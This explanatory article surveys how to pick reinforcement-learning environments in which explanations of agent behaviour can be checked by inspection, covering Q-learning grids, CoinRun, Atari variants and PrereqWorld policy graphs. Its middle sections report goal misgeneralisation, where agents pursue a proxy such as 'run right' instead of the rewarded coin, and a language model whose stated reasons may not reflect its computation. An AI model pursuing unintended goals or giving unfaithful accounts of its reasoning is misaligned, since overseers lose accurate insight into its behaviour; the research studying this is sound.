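# Choosing a test environment for interpretable agents: complex enough to require learning, simple enough to check explanations by inspection

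## What does it mean to verify an agent's explanation by inspection, and why does the environment matter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Researchers have used it to build programs that play video games and control robots. Most of these programs make their decisions with a neural network, a very large formula with numerical settings that training adjusts, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision off those settings. Explainable reinforcement learning is a field that tries to supply the reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field.

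Researchers who develop a method for explaining agents have to test it, usually in a simulated environment. They train an agent there, produce an explanation of what it does, and verify the explanation by inspection, which means comparing it with the agent's behaviour and the environment to judge whether it is true. How much this can establish depends heavily on the environment they choose.

### How an agent learns

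The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is the simulated world. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes one of the available actions. The environment then moves to a new state according to its rules, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is its policy. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by 0.95 to the power k.

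One of the simplest training methods is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and the one implied by the latest step. In a small environment, the estimates fit in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, which a developer can read. A large environment requires a neural network to approximate the table, so the developer can no longer read the estimates entry by entry.

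### Explanations, plausible and faithful

An explanation is a claim about why an agent acts as it does, and it can take many forms. Some explanations are written in words. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent crosses a room with a green goal square and coloured objects that carry penalties, and the explanation describes how these affect its choice. Other explanations are pictures, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to make a saliency map, which is to blur one area of the screen at a time and measure how much the policy's output changes. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. A policy graph groups similar states and shows the expected moves between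 the groups.

A counterfactual explanation specifies a change to the state that would have altered the agent's action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches for the smallest such change and maps the surrounding states in which the action stays the same. Other explanations describe the network's internal computation, for instance by identifying a pattern of activity that appears whenever the agent is trying out a guess.

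These forms differ in how much a developer has to look at. Saulières sorts explanations by whether they concern a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. A claim about one action can be easy to examine. In *Why?* (2021), a user clicks on one state of a simulated taxi on a 5×5 grid and asks why the taxi moved south. The answer is that the taxi's position and the passenger's position mattered, and the user can see both on the grid. A claim about the whole policy, however, covers every state the agent might meet.

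Looking at the grid shows that the taxi's answer makes sense, but not that it is true. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it describes what produces the behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, where an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without describing the computation that produced the output.

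A small experiment shows how naturally people supply plausible explanations. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people videos of a Q-learning agent crossing FrozenLake, a grid of ice tiles with holes, and asked them to explain what was happening. One inference was that the agent meant to reach the exit "as safely as possible". This fits everything in the videos but gets the goal wrong, because the reward did not encode safety, and an agent rewarded only at the exit will learn to avoid holes anyway.

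A match between an agent's explanation and the correct answer does not show that the explanation is faithful either. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model to decide whether to intervene and to state a reason. Training raised the share of cases in which the stated type of intervention matched the correct one from 0.378 to as much as 0.474. The paper does not treat this as greater faithfulness, because the model seems to construct its explanation while reasoning rather than read it from something already inside it. For robots, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring the stated reasoning to be a causal link in the computation of the action. Verifying this requires interventions, which are deliberate changes made to test whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

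A developer who only compares an explanation with a recording has tested its plausibility. To test its faithfulness by inspection, the developer must identify something that would be visible if the explanation were true and absent if it were false, and then look for it. This is easy in some environments.

### Inspection on an 8×8 grid

*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) uses a very small environment. A simulated cleaning robot travels across an 8×8 grid to an exit. Two cells hold patches of dirt and a few others hold vases. The robot receives a reward of 0.5 the first time it cleans each patch in an episode (one run from start to finish), −1.0 for breaking a vase, and 1.0 for reaching the exit, which ends the episode. A state consists of the robot's cell and whether each patch is clean, so there are 64 × 2² = 256 states. The agent learns by tabular Q-learning with a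 discount factor of 0.95.

Suppose the robot is five steps from the exit but turns aside to a patch two steps away, and the explanation given is that the patch is still dirty. (The example is hypothetical but uses the study's rewards.) The developer can first work out whether the detour earns more reward. Going straight to the exit is worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Going to the patch, coming back and then leaving is worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.95⁸, or about 1.14, so the detour is better. If the patch were seven steps away, the detour would be worth only about 0.76, and a well-trained robot should go straight to the exit.

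That calculation gives the developer a known answer, a fact about correct behaviour established independently of the explanation. It does not show why this robot turned aside. To find out, the developer can look up the same cell in the table with the patch marked clean. If the highest-rated action is now to head for the exit, the dirt made the difference. If it is still to turn aside, the explanation is false. This check is less reliable for states the robot seldom visited in training, because their entries may have barely changed from their starting values.

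The example above explains a single choice, but Hilpert and colleagues built the grid to test an explanation of learning. They had found that people who watch a robot fail repeatedly often conclude that it is learning nothing, even though its estimates may be changing a great deal. To correct this, they use a signal called Insight, which is the average absolute temporal-difference error over the last five steps. A human teacher is supposed to read a high value as a sign that the robot has just learned something.

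They set two requirements for the environment. Changes inside the agent must map directly onto observable events, and the task must leave room for a teacher to intervene and to misread what is happening. The grid meets the first requirement well. Early in training, the signal jumps right after the robot reaches dirt, a vase or the exit. High peaks appear within the first 2,400 steps, before the robot visibly collects rewards more often. Later the peak moves back from the exit towards the start, as expected in Q-learning, because each correction passes the value of the exit one step further back along the route.

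Hilpert and colleagues compute the signal from the same quantity that drives learning, so its faithfulness is largely built in. It is not entirely built in, because their printed formula uses the estimate for the action the robot takes next, while standard Q-learning uses the estimate for the best available action, and the two differ when the robot explores at random. The simulation shows that the signal behaves as designed, but not whether people would read it correctly, because no teachers were involved. The agent also contained no neural network, and Hilpert and colleagues themselves call gridworlds a "simplified testbed".

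### A requirement with two sides

A testbed, an environment chosen or built to test a method, should be complex enough to require learning and simple enough for a developer to check an agent's explanations by inspection.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on a game in which it sorts coloured shapes into four buckets under a hidden rule. There are two possible rules, and they never send the same shape to the same bucket. The agent isn't told which rule is in force and has to work it out from whether the game accepts its moves. The researchers chose this version because they know the hidden rule, expect a simple strategy (try one rule, switch if the move fails) and can check in recorded games whether the agent follows it. Milani and colleagues also call for benchmark environments that allow comparison with a ground truth where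 possible.

For *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) asked people to defend a base in the video game StarCraft II alongside an AI helper. The work was part of an explainable-AI programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Their first scenario failed because it needed a highly capable helper, whose behaviour was far too varied to explain in each participant's session of about an hour. They concluded that there must be a "careful balance" between the environment, the agent and the way explanations reach people.

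It is hard to balance these two requirements because the things that make a task worth learning also add to what a developer must check. The clearest example is the number of states. Each extra patch of dirt doubles the number of states in the cleaning robot's world, so ten patches would give 65,536 states and twenty about 67 million, too many to read through in a table, even though the rules would be no longer. Delayed reward also makes checking harder. If an action is rewarded only forty steps later, the developer has to trace everything in between to check an explanation of it.

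Explanations are even harder to check when several strategies work well. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* contrasts Pong, where a high score implies that the agent can return the ball, with tasks such as foraging, where many strategies do well enough. In those tasks, a developer has to distinguish between explanations that all predict a good score and, for long stretches, the same moves.

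Explanation methods run into these limits too. Milani and colleagues point out that summaries of selected episodes become less useful in complex environments, since the selected moments may be too far apart to form a coherent picture. According to *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026), methods that summarise whole policies need so much computation that they are limited to small, single-agent environments. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that most successful accounts of networks' internal workings come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, while the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic environments remain largely unknown.

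In the smallest environments, the agent may learn so little that almost any sensible explanation fits. Gymnasium's *Toy Text* documentation describes a family of environments, including FrozenLake and the taxi grid, that are designed to be extremely simple and easy to learn, and recommends them for debugging learning programs. They are also convenient for checking whether a method of explanation runs at all.

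### Simple in what respect?

"Simple" can describe the environment, the policy or the explanation, and a good deal of confusion comes from running these together.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Its rules take a minute to learn, but on an 8×8 playing area without inner walls, a player and four boxes can be arranged in about 38 million ways. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of planning inside a network that plays the game. It describes the network's behaviour as "complex enough to be interesting" and its size, 1.29 million parameters, as small enough to analyse part by part. Both descriptions are of the network rather than the game, so whether Sokoban is a good testbed needs a separate argument.

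A policy can be simple even in an environment that is not especially small. For a user study on a 20×20 maze, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) used a short comparison policy. The agent moves up if its vertical position is below 10, otherwise moves down, and stays put if something is in the way. About 98 per cent of participants correctly answered a recall question about this policy. In Tan and colleagues' sorting game, a six-layer network arrives at a strategy that is easy to describe.

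An explanation can also be short because it leaves things out. When researchers fit a small decision tree to imitate a large network, they can read the tree, but as Milani and colleagues observe, it only approximates the original policy. The tree may be easy to understand yet wrong about the states that matter.

To verify an explanation by inspection, a developer needs an environment whose rules have consequences they can work out, which is not quite the same as an environment with few states. The policy should be too complicated for the developer to have guessed from the rules. The explanation should be short enough to read and specific enough that it could be wrong.

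### Who does the inspecting

The inspector in this sense is a developer, who knows the rules and rewards, can put the agent into any state, and can rerun a situation with one thing changed. An end user usually has none of these advantages. The Insight signal is meant for teachers without technical training, but the researchers checked it themselves, with access to the agent's estimates. The StarCraft participants in Druce and colleagues' study knew the game well but still came in with badly mistaken ideas of how the AI worked.

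User studies instead measure whether people understand an explanation and can use it. This matters too, and Milani and colleagues complain that only 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed included such a study. They add that asking people whether they believe an explanation is useful is not enough, because they may be wrong. Developers can also be wrong. Druce and colleagues at first thought an agent in the arcade game Amidar was dodging its enemies, when it had only memorised its moves.

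## When is an environment complex enough for there to be learning to explain?

The Amidar agent had memorised its moves, so it had no strategy for dodging enemies to explain. A developer can catch this early by checking whether the environment forces an agent to learn a policy that responds to the current state. In such an environment, random play and a simple hand-written rule should both fail, the agent's score should rise with training, and a memorised sequence of actions should fail on unseen layouts. An environment that passes all these tests can still be too simple if two different explanations predict the same behaviour in it.

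### Tests for a trivial task

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments, describes failing to compare an agent with "stupid baselines" as a common error. The comparison shows whether a much simpler agent, or even a random policy, can solve the environment. A good score is no evidence of a strategy if random play also earns one, and if a one-line rule earns one, the developer could have written the explanation before training began.

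A result from CoinRun shows why the hand-written rule matters. CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this kind and tested it on 50,000 others in which the coin lay in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, which looks like partial success at finding coins. But a rule that only ever moved right, switching at random between running, jumping and pressing down, got the coin in 55.50 per cent. The other 3.63 points may come from avoiding monsters and lava. (The paper promotes a company's proprietary method, but this comparison doesn't depend on it.)

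A rule can also solve part of a task, which is harder to notice. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, put an agent in a room with four objects and rewarded it for choosing the odd one out. One object is unique in some respect, such as colour, while the other attributes come in pairs (two pentagons and two triangles, say), so the agent has to compare all four. In a two-dimensional version of the room, agents trained on reward alone scored moderately well, but they had learned to solve the task only when the odd object differed in position or colour. They hardly ever learned to use shape or texture. If each of these four attributes mattered equally often, an agent that always solved the position and colour cases and guessed on the others would score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5 per cent. A developer who saw only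 the average might look for a weak general understanding of oddness, when the agent had learned to use only two of the four attributes.

A single run can mislead about whether the score rises with training. Patterson and colleagues plot the progress of one agent in a small maze with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, so an episode of T steps is worth 0.99 to the power T − 1. The curve starts just below 0.2 because the agent stumbled on the goal in its first episode. It then falls to almost nothing during a very long second episode, and ends between 0.84 and 0.86, when the agent reliably reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps. Thirty agents trained by the same method differed widely, and Patterson and colleagues regard averages over three or five runs as risky in most cases. Because of this variation, an explanation that is true of one trained agent may be false of another.

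They also warn against making a task easier to make training work, for instance by shortening episodes or varying the starting positions. An agent that sometimes starts beside the goal may never need to learn the route. A developer who makes such a change should run the simple baselines again.

If an environment always starts the same way and contains no randomness, an agent can earn the full reward by memorising a fixed list of actions, without using what it observes. To test for this, the developer can record the actions from a successful run and replay them on a new layout. If the replay fails where the agent succeeds, the agent's policy must be using what it observes.

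In a 2020 study of CoinRun, networks trained on a fixed set of 100 levels completed more than 99.9 per cent of those levels, but only about 63 per cent of new ones. *Witness* (2026) describes a similar check for interactive puzzle games, using reserved layouts that follow the same rules as the training layouts. In the game with the largest early gain, the average number of levels completed on the training layouts rose from 1.19 to 6.44 after ten steps of training. The gains carried over to the reserved layouts, and the gap between the two sets did not grow with training, whereas memorising solutions should have widened it.

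### What a seven-state world can settle

A very small environment can still answer some questions. Patterson and colleagues recommend starting with a "diagnostic environment", which is built around a single issue and for which the experimenter is highly confident of the outcome beforehand. To test an agent's memory, for example, one might build a small grid in which it must remember that pressing a button unlocks a reward. The cause of a surprising result is then much easier to find than in a large game.

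A classic example is Baird's counterexample, a seven-state environment from 1995. In it, a program uses temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, to estimate the value of one policy from actions chosen by another. Every reward is zero, so the correct value of every state is also zero, but the program's estimates grow without limit. This happens because the states share parameters, so correcting one estimate changes the others, and the errors build on each other.

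Seven states are enough here because the question is whether an algorithm always converges on an answer, and a single case where it doesn't disproves that. Later methods have also performed poorly in this environment. Emphatic TD should converge there in theory, but Patterson and colleagues report that its estimates vary so much in practice that it converges very poorly without careful tuning.

Baird's environment, however, contains no learned strategy. The policy is fixed in advance, and the program only has to estimate its value. To test whether an explanation method can recover a strategy, a developer needs a strategy learned in training and at least one plausible alternative that the method could report by mistake. The 8×8 cleaning grid of Hilpert and colleagues is closer to Baird's environment in this respect. Their signal tracks the size of the corrections in Q-learning, and it would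 be just as informative if the robot's final route were obvious.

Patterson and colleagues are generally wary of new environments. Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, began in Andrew Moore's doctoral work, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later changed its hill, actions and rewards. That version remained the standard for over 20 years. A new environment has had no such refinement, and a researcher who keeps adjusting it until an algorithm learns may end up favouring that algorithm. The same could happen with explanations if a developer keeps adjusting a testbed until the explanations look right. Patterson and colleagues exempt diagnostic environments because these are meant to isolate one issue and make a conceptual point.

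### "Seeks the coin" and "runs right"

Suppose an agent has passed every test for triviality. The developer knows that it has learned something but may still be unable to tell what. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a calculation on a small grid. For a path τ that a policy has taken, they compute

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

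where the sum runs over possible goals R, p(τ | R) is the probability of the path for an agent pursuing that goal, and η(R) is the weight given to the goal beforehand. They make the same calculation for policies without any goal and compare the two. A policy that had memorised a route, and got stuck when the starting point moved, had a probability of only 0.07 of being goal-directed. For a policy that found the goal wherever it lay, the figure was 0.9999. It was also 0.9999 for a policy that walked confidently to the place where the goal used to be.

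Langosco and colleagues call this last kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in a new setting but behaves as though it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a deliberately simple game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with unseen levels. A program generates each level from a number, so new levels are easy to produce. The coin is at the far right of every level.

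In these levels, "the agent seeks the coin" and "the agent runs right" predict practically the same behaviour. Watching more recordings doesn't help, as Bayes' rule makes clear:

odds after watching = odds before × P(behaviour | seeks the coin) / P(behaviour | runs right)

If both explanations give the behaviour the same probability, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, however many levels the developer watches. Training can't separate the two explanations either, because both policies collect the same reward.

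Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to test whether their agent had learned to get the coin or to run right. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. But the coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall instead. To check this, they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "runs right" much better than "heads for the wall".

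The agent in the same experiment had two trained parts, an actor that picked its actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimate. A developer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would wrongly conclude that the actor was steering the agent toward the wall.

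"Runs right" describes the policy very well but perhaps not completely, because the coin may have had some influence. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often.

Surprisingly little variety in training changed what the agent learned. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The cheese always lay in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. When Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region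 was quite large. A developer therefore can't assume that a little randomness will be enough, and has to test the trained agent on levels where the explanations predict different behaviour.

### Cues that always occur together

Features other than position can also coincide with a reward. In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. The training mazes couldn't have revealed this, because the target in them was always a yellow line.

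Lampinen and colleagues designed their odd-one-out task so that, during training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. An agent could use any of the three to identify it. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, and the fourth was a distractor. Agents trained on reward alone mostly followed colour, the easiest feature.

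Other agents also had to predict short texts during training that explained the correct choice by a single feature, such as shape. In the test, these agents chose according to that feature more than 85 per cent of the time, although the texts had no effect on the reward. There were only three training runs per condition. Agents with the same rewards in the same rooms had therefore learned different policies, although their correct choices in training looked much the same.

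The texts in this experiment were training material that changed what the agents learned, so the match between text and behaviour doesn't show that an agent can report its own reasons. The experiment is still useful for developing explanation methods because it produces agents whose preferred feature is largely known. A method that identified colour as the preferred feature of an agent trained on shape texts would probably be wrong, and the training rooms alone would never reveal the error.

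### What happens when Atari games get easier

In both cases, the researchers had made the cues coincide. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for coincidences already present in standard Atari games. Even Pong has one. The opposing paddle follows the ball up and down by a fixed rule, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that agents rely on the paddle's height. A high score implies that the agent can return the ball, but doesn't show how it knows where the ball is. A map of the important parts of the screen highlights the ball and both paddles, so a viewer could easily conclude that the agent is tracking the ball.

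Delfosse and colleagues change the games by overwriting values in the memory of the simulated console. In one version of Pong, the opposing paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This removes the shortcut without making the game harder for a player who watches the ball. Others stop all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, or remove the monkeys and coconuts that threaten the player in Kangaroo. The collection contains more than 224 variations on over 33 games.

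The study tested about 130 people on 15 games, each with one variation. Everyone practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Average human scores rose on 13 of the 15 variations. They fell slightly on Bank Heist and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard learning methods tested, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

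These results are strong evidence that agents with high scores in the original games depend on details that people don't need, but weaker evidence about which details. A colour change also gives a network images unlike any it has trained on, so it may fail to recognise an object even if its strategy was sound. Delfosse and colleagues partly address this by testing agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still hurt their performance. The comparison with people also has a weakness, because they always played the variation last, after more practice.

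The Pong variation is more informative than most because it can show that a particular rival explanation is false. If the agent were just watching the ball, a motionless opponent should make little difference. A general fall in scores across many games only gives a developer reason to be suspicious.

### Does variety make a network easier to read?

The variety of levels in training may affect how easy a network is to interpret, as well as which explanations a developer can rule out. Researchers who studied CoinRun in 2020 suspected that networks trained on too few levels are harder to interpret.

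They had trained a network on an unlimited supply of generated levels and looked for features, patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable. In the third of its five image-processing layers they found features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and other objects. To check that the network used these features, they edited its weights by hand to make it ignore the buzzsaw feature. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while losses to enemies hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited network lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them, so it must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides that feature.

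They noticed that readable features appeared only for objects, and that the game varied the arrangement of objects from level to level. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops readable features at a given level of detail (small visual patterns, say, or whole objects) if and only if its training varies enough at that level. They reasoned that a person can read a feature only if it is fairly general, and that training doesn't push a network to develop general features when memorised details work just as well.

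To test this, they varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers independently examined eight features in each network, without being told how many levels it had been trained on. They judged whether each feature responded consistently to the same kind of object, and whether its effect on the network's estimate of success made sense. For instance, an effect from a background object counted against the feature. The table gives averages over the two networks, and the ratings are also averaged over both researchers.

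| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed over 99 per cent of the levels they had trained on, so their training scores did not reveal the difference. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained until the end of each level, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

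The trend is large, but the ratings behind it are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on from the smoothness of its estimates, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. They described the hypothesis as "highly unproven". They had also generated new artwork for the objects, hoping that this lower-level variety would give clearer pictures of what individual parts of the network respond to. It made no noticeable difference, and they suggested that variety may matter only when the task requires the network to deal with it.

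Later studies bear on the hypothesis but don't repeat this test. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2024) examined whether networks group game states by meaning. Earlier work on Atari games had left this question open because the scenes are so fixed that states with similar meanings also look alike, so the 2024 study used Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels. *Facts in Stats* (2025) found that language models trained on text with little variety develop poor internal features, and that retraining the last layer on varied text doesn't repair them. Features learned from varied text could still support perfect performance after the last layer was retrained on text with little variety. This supports the proposed link between variety and general features, but the study measured performance and did not test whether a person could interpret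 the features.

The 2020 network also had the coin problem, despite its readable features. When other researchers ran it on levels with the coin moved, the network went past the coin to the end of the level unless it happened to bump into it. They also repeated the search for features on such levels and found several that mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, where there had previously been one clear coin feature. The behaviour is clear enough, but the finding about features is uncertain, partly because their levels came from a slightly different version of the game. Training on many layouts had made the objects readable, but the coin had always been at the end of the level.

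A developer who wants a simple testbed could inspect a hundred fixed levels one by one, but if the hypothesis holds, a network trained on them may be close to unreadable. It would be safer to use few rules and kinds of object, and have the program generate as many layouts as possible.

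## What makes an environment simple enough for a developer to check an explanation?

To check an explanation of an agent's action, a developer has to read the state, work out what each available action would lead to, and rerun the situation with one thing changed. These steps depend on different properties of the environment, and an environment can have some of those properties without the others, so "simple" is too vague a requirement to design for.

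### Reading the state

A developer can compare an explanation with a state only if both refer to things the developer can recognise. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained agents on MsPacman, an Atari maze game, compressed the screen images into 16 numbers and fitted a decision tree to each agent's choices. In one state, the tree picks action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Anyone can follow these three steps, and the study had 50 people work out a tree's choices this way. But nobody can look at the screen and judge whether the tree's reason is sensible, because the features have no names. Feature 13 might respond to a ghost, a pellet or a corner of the maze. The study also includes LunarLander, a landing task whose inputs are physical quantities such as velocity, angle and whether a leg is touching the ground. Qian and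 colleagues point out that a reader can interpret the formulas fitted for this task directly.

Named objects help most when there are few of them. An explanation that cites one object implies that the others made no difference, which a developer can test by removing them one at a time and rerunning the agent. This takes three reruns with four objects and 39 with forty, where removing the others in pairs would take 741 more.

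Discrete states let the developer test every nearby case. If an agent on a grid supposedly turned back because a ghost was two cells away, the developer can put the ghost one, two and three cells away and check whether the agent turns back each time. If distance varies continuously, the developer can only try a sample of distances and may miss a narrow range in which the agent acts differently.

The state should also be fully visible. An agent that relies on something it saw earlier can act differently on two screens that look identical, and a developer can't tell whether the explanation is false or the agent has remembered something. The sorting agent of Tan and colleagues has to remember which moves the game has accepted, so a developer needs the record of the whole game to check its reasons.

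### Predicting and rerunning

A developer can't work out the correct answer without knowing the environment's rules. For example, if a developer hadn't known the cleaning robot's exact rewards, they could have said only that its detour looked reasonable.

Testing an explanation by intervention requires repeatable resets. To find out whether an object caused a decision, the developer returns the agent to the same state without the object. If the environment can't return to that state, or if chance events turn out differently the second time, a change in the agent's action may not be due to the missing object. In a simulator, the developer can usually reuse the same random numbers. Otherwise, the developer needs many runs to separate the object's effect from chance.

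Explanations are easier to check when chains of consequence are short, because the possibilities multiply with every step. If every action has four possible results, five actions in a row have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of results, and an explanation based on the fifth step depends on all of them.

### PrereqWorld

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) introduced PrereqWorld, an environment that has nearly all these properties. It is an abstract version of a manufacturing task with m kinds of item, one of which is the goal. The agent can hold at most one of each. Every item has a list of prerequisites, possibly empty, and no item can depend on itself, even indirectly. The agent has m actions, one for trying to make each item. An attempt has no effect if the agent already holds the item or lacks a prerequisite.

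Making an item usually uses up its prerequisites. In Topin and Veloso's formula, each prerequisite separately has probability ρ of surviving, although they introduce ρ as controlling the probability that an item is lost. When ρ = 0, making an item always uses up all its prerequisites, and the environment is deterministic. Each action earns −1 unless it produces the goal item, which earns 0 and ends the episode, so the best policy takes the fewest actions to reach the goal.

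A state records which items the agent holds. Each item is either present or absent, so m items give 2^m states: 32 for five items, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty. Half of these include the goal item and are final, so the agent has a choice to make in the remaining 16, 512 or 524,288. A developer could read through 16 states in a minute and 512 in an afternoon, but not half a million. The rules grow much more slowly. With twenty items, the prerequisites still fit in a twenty-line table, and each state lists at most twenty names. Episodes start from a random non-final state, so a developer can also easily start the agent in whichever of these states a check requires.

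### Comparing a policy graph with the prerequisites

One of the paper's examples has four items and ρ = 0. Item 1 is the goal and requires items 3 and 4. Item 2 also requires items 3 and 4, but no other item requires it. Item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Starting with no items, the agent should make 4, then 3, then 4 again (because making 3 uses up the first one), and finally 1.

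There are eight non-final states. Whether the agent holds item 2 makes no difference to the best action, so they reduce to four cases:

| Items held, ignoring item 2 | Best action | Total reward to come |
|---|---|---|
| Neither 3 nor 4 | Make 4 | −3 |
| Only 4 | Make 3 | −2 |
| Only 3 | Make 4 | −1 |
| Both 3 and 4 | Make 1 | 0 |

An Abstracted Policy Graph presents a policy in much the same way, with a node for each group of states and a probability on each arrow between them. The algorithm that builds the graph starts by grouping states according to the action the agent takes in them. For every group, it then calculates how much each item matters to the expected reward:

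I = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average expected rewards of the states without and with the item, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states in the group. The algorithm takes the group and item with the largest I, ignoring the sign, and splits the group into states with and without that item. It repeats this until no value exceeds a threshold. The probability on each arrow is the share of recorded moves from one group that ended in the other.

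A developer can check the finished graph against the prerequisites. The node where the agent makes item 1 should contain exactly the states with items 3 and 4. Topin and Veloso make this comparison in a larger example with eight items, where the prerequisites of item 1 are items 2 and 3. One node contains all the states with those two items, and the agent always makes item 1 there.

In the four-item world, item 2 shouldn't affect the grouping. If it does, either the agent has learned a pointless distinction or the graph is wrong. To find out which, the developer can start the agent with items 3 and 4, then with items 2, 3 and 4, and compare its actions.

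A developer can also check the probabilities on the arrows. With ρ = 0, nothing happens by chance, so every arrow should have a probability of 1. Working through the algorithm by hand shows that this check can reveal an error. The agent makes item 4 in four of the eight states, two with an expected reward of −3 and two with −1. The importance of item 3 in this group is (−3 + 1) × √(½ × ½), or −1. Topin and Veloso set the threshold for PrereqWorld at 1, and the algorithm splits a group only if the importance exceeds it. It would therefore keep the four states together and draw arrows to "make 3" and "make 1", each with a probability of 0.5, even though each state leads to only one of those actions. A developer who knows the rules will notice the fractions immediately, and a slightly lower threshold removes the problem.

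These comparisons test the graph as an account of behaviour. Any policy that plays well will follow the prerequisites, however it works internally, because they are facts about the environment. The 2019 experiments used no neural network, because Topin and Veloso calculated the best policy directly from the rules. With a trained network, a mismatch could also mean that the agent had learned the task badly.

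### Size and accuracy of the graphs

Topin and Veloso built graphs for worlds with 5 to 30 items, or 32 to 1,073,741,824 states. For every setting they generated 100 sets of prerequisites. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, while the number of states doubled with each item. They conclude that the size of a graph depends more on the number of actions needed to reach the goal than on the number of states.

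This is partly because of how they generated the worlds. They accepted only sets of prerequisites for which the expected number of actions was within 10 per cent of 2m, so the largest worlds took about 60 actions. The number of states grew by a factor of more than 30 million, but the task length grew only sixfold. The result therefore shows that a policy need not be hard to summarise when there are a huge number of states, provided that the chain of steps stays fairly short, but it doesn't show what would happen with long chains.

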